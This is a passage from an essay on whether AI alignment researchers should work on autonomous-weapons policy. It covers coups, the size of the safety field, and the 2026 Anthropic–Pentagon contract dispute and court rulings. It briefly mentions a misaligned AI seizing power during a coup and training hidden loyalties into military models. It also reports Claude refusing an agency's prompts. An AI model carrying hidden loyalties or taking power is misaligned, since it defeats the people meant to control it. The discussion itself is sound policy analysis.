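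The Geneva text leaves alignment researchers little room to redefine an autonomous weapon. They could still help with the sections on testing and on reviewing modified systems, which France and the United States consider unfinished.

### Who controls the weapons at home

In 2019 Bogosian concluded that the debate over autonomous weapons should turn from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, a question he considered more important and more neglected. Lee Sharkey, now an alignment researcher, had raised the problem in a comment on an earlier post of Bogosian's.

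A ruler who needs soldiers to put down a revolt has to keep enough people loyal to fill an army. Sharkey argued that fully autonomous weapons could end this dependence. The regime would no longer need a mutually beneficial bargain with its population, could easily crush all dissent, and would need less approval to attack other countries. He called this the largest single reason for disagreeing with Bogosian.

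Bogosian came to accept that this was a real danger. He noted that soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and that the police and army had made Evo Morales step down in Bolivia. But he doubted that the weapons would make most revolts much harder. Rebels might get their own AI, and a government that sent machines against its people could provoke a bigger revolt. Automation might also leave the government with fewer people to call on, because it would replace troops such as air-defence gun crews, who could otherwise be sent to guard a palace gate. He still saw a significant risk of autocracy, and later agreed with a commenter that bad governments would probably gain the most stability.

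The Geneva talks do little about this. The CCW covers civil wars but not riots and similar disturbances, so a new protocol might not apply when a government used armed drones against protesters. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help only if it made a ruler depend on many people. A ruler who wants 10,000 drones over the capital needs 10,000 willing operators if each can handle one drone. If each can handle 100, the ruler needs only 100 operators and could probably find them.

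More recent discussion deals with AI in general. *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post, is about the possibility of a small group using AI to seize power. One commenter argued that a coup attempt would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If that is right, preventing coups would also help prevent AI takeover.

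Ordinary progress in alignment would help plotters as much as anyone else, but alignment researchers know how someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model and how hard it would be to detect. They could help check military software for hidden loyalties, or design controls that prevent any one person from changing whose orders the weapons follow. Bogosian supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, but the rule would do little without such controls, because whoever controlled the software could delete it.

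Armies would probably find alignment researchers hardest to replace in this work. But the governments most likely to misuse the weapons are the least likely to allow inspections. Outside checks would mostly protect countries that are still democratic, and only if those countries put the checks in place before somebody attempted a coup.

### The size of the AI safety field

A September 2025 count found the equivalent of about 620 full-time people in technical AI safety and 490 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. It used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and the number of safety staff at each was estimated from its website. The same person's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so non-technical work had grown faster.

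The method misses people who work on safety at universities and companies that don't call themselves safety organisations. A researcher at CHAI, Russell's centre, said it had about 18 technical safety staff, while the count gave it 10. The method also overcounts some people, because the list includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

Safety staff at companies are the hardest to count. According to a summary by the website Mentat, Olson (2026) counted about 373 at four companies, or 3.4% of their workforce, in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. That includes about 200 at OpenAI, where the 2025 count has only 15 technical people. The two counts probably define safety work differently, and using the larger number would raise the technical total to about 800. Technical staff had also been growing by 21% a year, so a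 reasonable guess for late 2026 is between 750 and 1,000.

By the 2025 count, the whole AI safety field is about six to ten times the size of autonomous weapons policy, which has perhaps 110 to 190 people. Under the logarithmic rule, and with equal tractability, someone of average ability in both fields should stay in AI safety if advanced AI is more than about ten times as important as autonomous weapons, as most people in the alignment community probably believe.

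There are fewer good figures for funding. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large foundation previously called Open Philanthropy, estimates that 30 to 60 people decide on AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for each funder, but some money appears twice because funders also give through one another. A footnote in the LessWrong copy puts Coefficient's 2025 giving across all causes at around $1 billion, but the footnote's author didn't know how much went to unpublished AI safety grants.

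Multiplying headcount by $150,000 a person, the rate used earlier for weapons policy, gives a rough cost of $93 million a year for technical work and $73 million for non-technical work. Technical work probably costs much more than this, because AI companies pay more per person and experiments need expensive computing.

### What else needs their time

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of them are junior and need supervision, but organisations can't find enough experienced researchers to provide it. They also struggle to hire research managers and people who combine technical knowledge with policy experience. The researcher who would be most useful in Geneva is therefore probably someone AI safety organisations already want.

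The pool of researchers suited to weapons testing is much smaller than 620. The 2025 count lists about 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which specialise in evaluating AI models. Another 120 or so work for groups that specialise in interpretability, which weapons testing would need less. If five of the evaluators moved to weapons, their three organisations would lose about 5% of their staff, and technical AI safety as a whole would lose less than 1%.

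### Four kinds of commitment

Alignment researchers can help without leaving their field. The times in this table are rough estimates, with 46 working weeks in a year:

| Commitment | Time for one person | Alignment work displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | An hour | Almost none |
| A week of expert testimony | Two weeks, with preparation | 0.04 person-years |
| A six-month paper | Six months | 0.5 person-years, or 1 for a supervisor |
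| A change of career | Ten years or more | At least 10 person-years |

The higher figure for a supervisor assumes that the author normally makes five junior researchers 20% more productive, and that nobody else takes over supervising them.

All 620 technical researchers could read and sign a letter in about 16 working weeks combined, less time than one paper would take. But a signature may not commit anyone to much. In 2018, Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google still signed a Pentagon contract in 2026 without restrictions on such weapons. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that employees found it harder to push back than in 2018 because automation was cutting jobs across the industry.

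A week of testimony seems more worthwhile if the researcher already knows the subject. Someone who first needed three months to learn the laws of war would give up about seven times as much other work. Most researchers could avoid that by testifying alongside a military lawyer and answering only the technical questions.

A paper can go into more detail, but the work may be wasted if nobody with authority wants it. Alex Turner, then an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms for military use of Google's AI. By his account in Transformer, experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he said Hassabis told him to send it to two senior policy staff, who had not dealt with it by the time Google signed its Pentagon deal. Turner resigned, according to the OECD's *Google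 DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). A researcher considering six months of work on a testing standard should first find an official who has asked for one.

Changing careers would take far more time away from alignment research than the other options, and it would be hard to reverse because the field moves so quickly. But it could give researchers a security clearance and the trust of people in the armed forces, which short visits can't. One or two people who changed careers could find out what officials need to know and bring in other researchers for a week at a time. If ten people did so, the field would lose at least 100 person-years of work over a decade, and the later ones would add much less than the first few.

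### Who else could do the work

Policy specialists could do much of this work. They could follow the negotiations and draft most of the rules, and would need technical help only with questions such as how to test a retrained model. The 490 non-technical people in the 2025 count include staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which already studies military AI. But people who understand both AI and policy are scarce in AI safety too, so moving them would also take away from AI safety work.

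New entrants are more plentiful. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some of those rejected must be good enough at machine learning to test a targeting system. They would need supervisors, who could come from robotics, aviation safety or self-driving car companies. The 2025 paper is evidence that outsiders can do this work. It lists affiliations with neurobiology at Harvard, Harvard's Kennedy School and the Army War College, but none with an alignment organisation.

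Separate funding would also help. Lex International already funds work on autonomous weapons, and another funder could pay for a team of ten testers, psychologists and military lawyers with $1.5 million a year, at $150,000 a person. The funder would need its own staff to choose projects, because AI safety grantmakers already miss good opportunities for lack of time. Even if none of the money came from AI safety donors, the funder could harm alignment research by hiring from the field. If it recruited elsewhere and paid ten alignment researchers to review the team's work for two weeks each, alignment research would lose less than half a person-year. Checking for hidden loyalties is the main work that would be hard to recruit for elsewhere, since few people outside alignment research know how to do it.

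## Whether AI developers and their staff can stay out

Hiring outsiders to test weapons would leave alignment researchers free for their own work only if their employers stayed out of military business, and several of the largest have not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ many alignment researchers, and all three have agreed to supply the Pentagon with general-purpose models. The same model can help a student with an essay and summarise intelligence reports for an army, so a researcher who makes it more reliable is also improving a military product, whether or not they chose to work on one.

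### Company promises before 2026

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven, and they succeeded. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but the programme carried on with other suppliers. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, the programme grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets. The American military and a NATO command now use the software, and in November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for it worth about $300 million.

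The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge, which Hassabis and DeepMind signed, covered only lethal autonomous weapons and carried no penalty for breaking it. Google and OpenAI also made their own promises, which each could withdraw without anyone else's consent. Google removed the weapons commitment from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, though it still told customers not to develop weapons with its models.

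### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, more freedom than its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but the contract always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off after delivery, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep to these limits.

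In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

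In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also thought these weapons needed proper oversight, which did not exist yet, because they could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He did not claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, and he thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said he had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability and that it had not accepted.

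This puts Anthropic closer to Bogosian and Zając, who want better standards and tests, than to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. Much of the work of Anthropic's alignment researchers is meant to make models behave as people intend. If they succeed, they will remove the company's main reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Amodei's objection to surveillance was that a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole country. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up. His worry is similar to Sharkey's, that machines could let a government act without many people's cooperation.

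### The government's case

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives. He called their concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, unless it accepted "all lawful uses" within three days. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

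The government held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that commanders face too much uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

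Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California court found nothing to show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal or that Claude could do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object.

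A commander who might have to phone a company in the middle of an operation has a good reason to buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, and the court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. But the commander's concern doesn't justify making a firm that supplies army boots stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### The sanctions and the two courts

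On 27 February, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering Claude only when a contractor used it directly in Pentagon work. On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed him that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

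The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a separate court. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. In August the California court threw out the designation under that law, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The second covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

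By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The majority decided that the company's training of the model was enough, because training could limit what the military could do with it (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The court accepted as evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it did not require a bad motive (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The California order describes what seems to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

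Safety researchers routinely train models to refuse some requests. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can treat these refusals as a security risk even if nobody meant any harm. An alignment researcher who had never thought about weapons could therefore have helped create the behaviour the government cited in court.

In early December 2026 the California injunction still blocked the first designation, while the second remained in force. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases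 since 2018.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". But on 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Anthropic's cyber model through Amazon's cloud service for the American government.

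### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day that Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said that its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's. The terms differ mainly in who sets the limits and who can check them:

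| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden for now, even if legal | The AI may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data |
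| Means of checking | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the safety filters, and its cleared staff take part |

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons depends on other rules, and it may forbid very little by itself because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and American contract law that OpenAI's reading appears to be wrong. The published text gives a date for the directive only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control has no date. This matters in practice because the Pentagon is under orders to update the directive.

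OpenAI relied more on its technical safeguards. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on board. That is probably true of a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signals. The argument is less convincing for the targeting software that Bondar and Mande described, which could run in a data centre and send each drone its target before launch.

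OpenAI gained the ability, which Anthropic never had, to see whether the Pentagon keeps to the limits. It runs filters on the model and can update them. This is hard to reconcile with the government's argument in court that a supplier can "manipulate" a model it trains and then hands over. A supplier that operates the model every day can do so much more easily. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from a company that had agreed to "all lawful purposes", which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who sets the limits than about technical access.

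OpenAI and the Pentagon added the wording on purchased data to their contract on 2 March, after Amodei had publicly cited the practice of buying such data as an example of why the law was not enough. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clear, so it isn't certain that his argument caused the change. If it did, Anthropic helped improve a contract between two other parties.

### The employees' letter and the alignment researchers

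Before the deadline, several hundred Google employees and a smaller number at OpenAI signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

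AI developers face the same problem as countries in an arms race. If one company refuses alone, it loses the contract and the military gets a model anyway, but several companies refusing together might change the terms. Employees could share their views with each other but could not commit their employers to refusing. OpenAI had an agreement within days, and Google later signed one without restrictions on autonomous weapons.

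In the California case, 38 people who worked at major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI, including catastrophic misuse. The court cited their brief to support its finding that the government's actions would deter people from speaking, so they had some influence, probably without spending much time. The ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept any limit on weapons.

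It is hard to tell how many of these people were alignment researchers, partly because the open letter allowed anonymous signatures. A few had identifiable roles. Amodei, who ran Anthropic's side of the talks, co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016. In January he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, which implies that he drew on the work of people who had tested them. At Google, Alex Turner wrote contract language that the company didn't use. OpenAI promised to keep "safety and alignment researchers in the loop", but did not say how many there would be or whether they could stop anything.

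### What surveys of AI researchers found

Aguirre's claim that AI researchers overwhelmingly oppose an arms race has some support from surveys. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524 who replied, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer strongly opposed work on military surveillance tools (20%) or military logistics (6%).

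The response rate was only 17%, so the survey's figure could be far off. The true figure would be about 10% if no nonrespondents strongly opposed such work, and 93% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with firm views on the ethics of AI may have been more willing to answer.

A 2020 survey by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology seemed to find much less opposition. Only about a quarter of the American AI professionals who replied felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The sample was smaller, at 160 people, and a small share of those invited. More importantly, the survey asked about military work in general, not autonomous weapons. Someone could be glad to help the Pentagon predict engine failures and still refuse to work on a drone that chooses whom to attack, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

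Both surveys also came before the full-scale war in Ukraine and before chatbots made the respondents' field a large military business. Neither singled out alignment researchers. They suggest that a company's staff would resist weapons work more than other military work, as Google's did in 2018, but they are weak evidence of how many people would give up a job over it in 2026.

### Whether company terms matter more than treaties

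One reading of the dispute is that alignment researchers can no longer avoid the subject, and that those who want to limit autonomous weapons should focus on contracts before treaties. Diplomats in Geneva took more than a decade to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over actual limits by email for three months. A contract takes effect at once and doesn't need the consent of 128 governments. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a rule that all of them adopted would have a broad effect.

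Not every AI company took Anthropic's position, and Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers. A company's terms also cover only its own products, and many autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, don't need a large language model. The Pentagon and Russia could still have bought such weapons if every AI company in the United States had taken Anthropic's position.

Public rules matter more when contracts allow "all lawful uses", the wording the Pentagon prefers, because the law then sets the limits on the model. OpenAI's clause on weapons also refers to Pentagon policy. One sentence in the revised directive could therefore tighten or loosen the limits on several companies' models. A researcher who wanted to influence those limits would probably achieve more by helping to write the directive than by pressing their employer for stricter terms that the Pentagon can refuse.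 An international treaty would have a similar effect if the United States joined it.

Alternatively, a few executives, lawyers and policy staff may be able to handle this while the researchers continue their usual work. The court record supports this view. Two men conducted most of the negotiation by email, and the record names Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, as the Anthropic staff at the decisive meeting. They needed evidence about how Claude fails, but Anthropic would have collected much of that for its ordinary customers. If four companies each assigned five safety researchers to military contracts full time, those 20 people would make up between 2% and 3% of the technical AI safety field.

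Researchers at AI companies can spend little time on weapons, but that doesn't free them of moral responsibility for military uses of their work. Someone at OpenAI who makes a model better at following instructions makes it better for the Pentagon too. Moving to a university helps only partly, because companies can use published research. For a researcher who objects to any contribution, the choice of employer matters more than the choice between alignment and weapons policy. A researcher who mainly wants to reduce the danger from advanced AI can reasonably leave military contracts to colleagues, as long as someone who understands the models checks what those colleagues agree to.

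### What influence cost Anthropic

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that, if the sanctions took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, at least 20 times what the contract paid in a year. More than 100 business customers asked it what the designation meant for them. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and called the potential losses "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

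The California injunction prevented much of the damage, and when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion. A company that size can afford a long lawsuit, but a smaller one might accept whatever terms the Pentagon sets. Anthropic has argued that the Washington ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

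Anthropic lost access to the Pentagon as well as money. The Pentagon planned a working group of leading AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, and OpenAI said it would take part. Because the Pentagon calls Anthropic a security risk, the company will find it harder to advise on how to test autonomous weapons, a kind of research Amodei had offered to help with.

The dispute is also the best evidence so far for the fear of antagonising the military, which Aguirre dismissed in 2020. If the California court is right that the government was retaliating for public criticism, Anthropic might have escaped the sanctions by refusing quietly, and researchers who want to influence the Pentagon have reason to be cautious about campaigning. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refused contract term was the cause, staying quiet would not have helped, and a campaigner or academic with nothing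 to sell has much less to fear than a supplier.

The dispute may make officials less willing to listen to some alignment researchers, even those who had no part in it and have never said anything about autonomous weapons. When Hegseth announced the sanctions, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Many alignment researchers belong to the effective altruism movement or get funding from it.
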